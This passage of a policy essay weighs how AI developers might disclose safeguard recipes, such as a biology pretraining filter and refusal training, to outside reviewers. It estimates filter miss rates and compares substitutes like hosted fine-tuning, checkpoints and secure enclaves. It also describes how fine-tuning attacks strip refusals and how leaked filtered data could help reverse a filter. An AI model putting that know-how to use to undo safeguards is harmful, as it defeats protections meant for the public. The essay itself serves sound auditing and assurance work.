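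RUSI's report rates the risks of giving outsiders each kind of access to a model. It rates access to training data as high risk for accidental exposure and for "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about the process to build a similar model, but as low risk for jailbreaks. It rates changing a model's weights, which includes fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access, with high ratings for jailbreaks and for manipulation of the model.

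On these ratings, a developer worried about security would rather show a reviewer the data than let them fine-tune the model, though fine-tuning reveals the most about durability. But the high rating for manipulation assumes that the change persists and affects later users. A reviewer can fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer can delete it afterwards. Before then, the reviewer, or someone who steals the reviewer's login, could still use the altered copy to cause harm.

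The ratings are only indicative. They come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported, and cover only closed models. Pretraining text and safety examples also share one category, so the low rating for jailbreaks doesn't show whether leaked safety data would help an attacker.

### One filter at four levels of detail

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter in the kind of detail that companies usually withhold. The table uses that detail to show what each level of the recipe would add if a company used the same filter and disclosed it in stages.

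| Level | What the reviewer learns | What the reviewer can newly conclude | What others could gain from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the method | The company filtered biology data | Which attacks to try first: biology papers in the prompt, and long fine-tuning on biology text | Very little, since an attacker would soon notice the missing knowledge |
| Description of the pipeline | A blocklist flags documents with two or more technical terms, and a classifier rechecks some of them | Which documents could slip through, and whether any training stage skipped the filter | A competitor could copy the design, and an attacker would know better what text to supply |
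| Statistics and samples | The filter flags 8.42% of web documents and catches 98% of relevant ones in a test, with excerpts of those it missed | Roughly how much relevant text remained, and how useful it was | A competitor would learn something about the mix of data, and an attacker which subjects the model still knows |
| Full data with hyperparameters | All 6,178 terms, the code, the removed documents, the remaining text and the training settings | Whether the filter ran as described, and how a model trained without it would compare | A competitor would get much of the recipe for the whole model, and an attacker a large set of documents for undoing the filter |

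The third level lets a reviewer estimate the text that got through. Let f be the share of documents the filter flags, p the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and r the share of relevant documents that it catches. After filtering, the share of the remaining documents that are relevant is

$$\frac{f\,p\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-f)}$$

With the published figures of 8.42%, 44% and 98%, this comes to about 0.08%. If the rates from testing hold for the real training text and the missed documents are of average length, the model was trained on about 400 million tokens of relevant text out of 500 billion tokens of web pages. If the filter had caught only 90% of the relevant documents, that figure would have been more than two billion.

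The documents the filter missed contain 400 million tokens, more than the 305 million used in the attack that failed to undo the filtering. The model must have learned much less from them than from the attackers' scientific papers, perhaps because the filter misses only documents with fewer than two of the technical terms. A reviewer who knew the miss rate but had no samples of the missed text could easily have been too pessimistic about the filter.

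The fourth level adds much more risk than the third because the removed documents are a collection of the text an attacker would need, mixed with irrelevant pages. The reviewer needs them mainly to rerun the filter or to train an unfiltered model for comparison. Training that model would be far too expensive at frontier scale, but the reviewer could try both with a small model without taking any data off the premises.

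A reviewer could check the miss rate without seeing the filter. The reviewer would collect 300 documents that the filter should remove, and the developer would run the filter on them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the filter catches all 300 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. A perfect result would be good evidence that the filter misses no more than about 1% of documents like these. But it wouldn't show that the developer had used the same filter on all the training text, or that the 300 documents resembled the ones that matter.

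### Why safety data is harder to separate

A pretraining filter is a separate program, so a developer can describe it without revealing much about the rest of the model. Refusal training, by contrast, usually happens during post-training, when the developer also teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and reason. Developers may mix refusals with ordinary training examples and use the same reinforcement learning to reward both good answers and proper refusals.

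A reviewer would learn fairly little from the refusal examples alone. Their effect may depend on the other training data, as it did in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, and on the order of training. To interpret the safety data, a reviewer would want the proportions of the data mix, the order of the stages, the learning rates and the rules for rewarding answers. These choices also make a model good at everything else. RUSI's matrix groups them together: "Methodology, pipelines, alignment techniques are the blueprint."

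In reinforcement learning, a developer may have no safety dataset to disclose. The model being trained generates its own answers, and another model scores them for helpfulness and harmfulness at once. The developer could share the prompts and scoring rules for dangerous subjects, but may use the same scoring model for all other subjects too.

A developer therefore gives up more by disclosing a refusal-training recipe than by disclosing a filtering recipe. The reviewer also gains less, because the re-tests suggest that a determined attacker can remove almost any refusal safeguard, whatever its recipe. The case for full disclosure is therefore weaker for refusal training than for filtering or unlearning, where similar-sounding methods have held up very differently. For refusal training, the case is strongest when the developer runs a fine-tuning service, because customers might damage refusals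 by accident.

### Substitutes for disclosure

The most useful substitute is fine-tuning access on the developer's servers, which lets the reviewer attack the safeguard without taking a copy of the weights. Companies have let outside researchers fine-tune models on their own data before, and Charnock and colleagues consider their second access level clearly feasible. They also cite a recommendation from the AI Evaluator Forum that evaluators should be able to fine-tune any model that its users can fine-tune. That would include every open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them.

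An interface that hides the loss and fixes the learning rate could make a weak safeguard look strong, because the reviewer couldn't try the smaller first steps that broke TAR. The developer may also be able to watch the attacks and prepare the next model for them, and Brundage and colleagues think a secure test environment should prevent this. Even with a good interface, the reviewer has to guess what attacks larger than any they can run would do.

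Paired checkpoints are copies of the model from just before and just after the developer added the safeguard. By fine-tuning both, a reviewer can see how much of the safeguard's effect an attack has undone. Developers already save checkpoints, and Charnock and colleagues include access to them at their first level. But Egler and colleagues found that the pair is of little use to a reviewer who can only ask questions. The pair also can't reveal damage from later training stages unless the reviewer gets the final model too. A pretraining filter acts before the model exists, so there is no earlier checkpoint, and the only real counterpart is a second model trained on unfiltered text.

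When reviewers write tests for the developer to run, as METR partly did for gpt-oss, the developer can keep both the weights and the recipe private. This is possible now and costs little, but the reviewer has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly and on the right model. For their second assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model under audit is the one the public uses. Neither check covers attacks that the reviewer didn't think to request, and a reviewer who knows little about the recipe will probably request the wrong ones more often.

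A company can disclose the recipe itself in a secure room, which limits what leaves the building. Companies already use such "clean rooms" when they negotiate mergers, and the Illinois Act allows a similar arrangement. For judging a safeguard, a room with only documents wouldn't be enough, because the reviewer needs to be able to search the datasets and run the code. Nobody could have found the overlap between RepNoise's test questions and its training data by reading a summary. A reviewer in a secure room also can't tell whether the company has left something out. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors do.

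Cryptography and special hardware might one day reduce the need for that trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor where a program can use data that the machine's operator can't read. The hardware can also attest which program it ran. Developers could use an enclave to run a reviewer's private test on a private model. Tlaie and Farrell examine such protections for remote evaluations, which need to protect both the evaluator's work and the developer's model. A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data.

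These tools are far from ready for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested enclaves on graphics processors, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate. Brundage and colleagues put cryptographic proof of training at their third assurance level and hardware attestation at their fourth. They guess that the third level could be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if serious investment begins soon.

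Even a perfect proof of training would establish only that a stated program ran on stated data. It wouldn't show whether the method produces a durable safeguard, and it couldn't rule out further training elsewhere without an account of all the developer's computing. An attested log of TAR's training would have recorded the contaminated retain set, but somebody would still have had to examine the data to notice the contamination.
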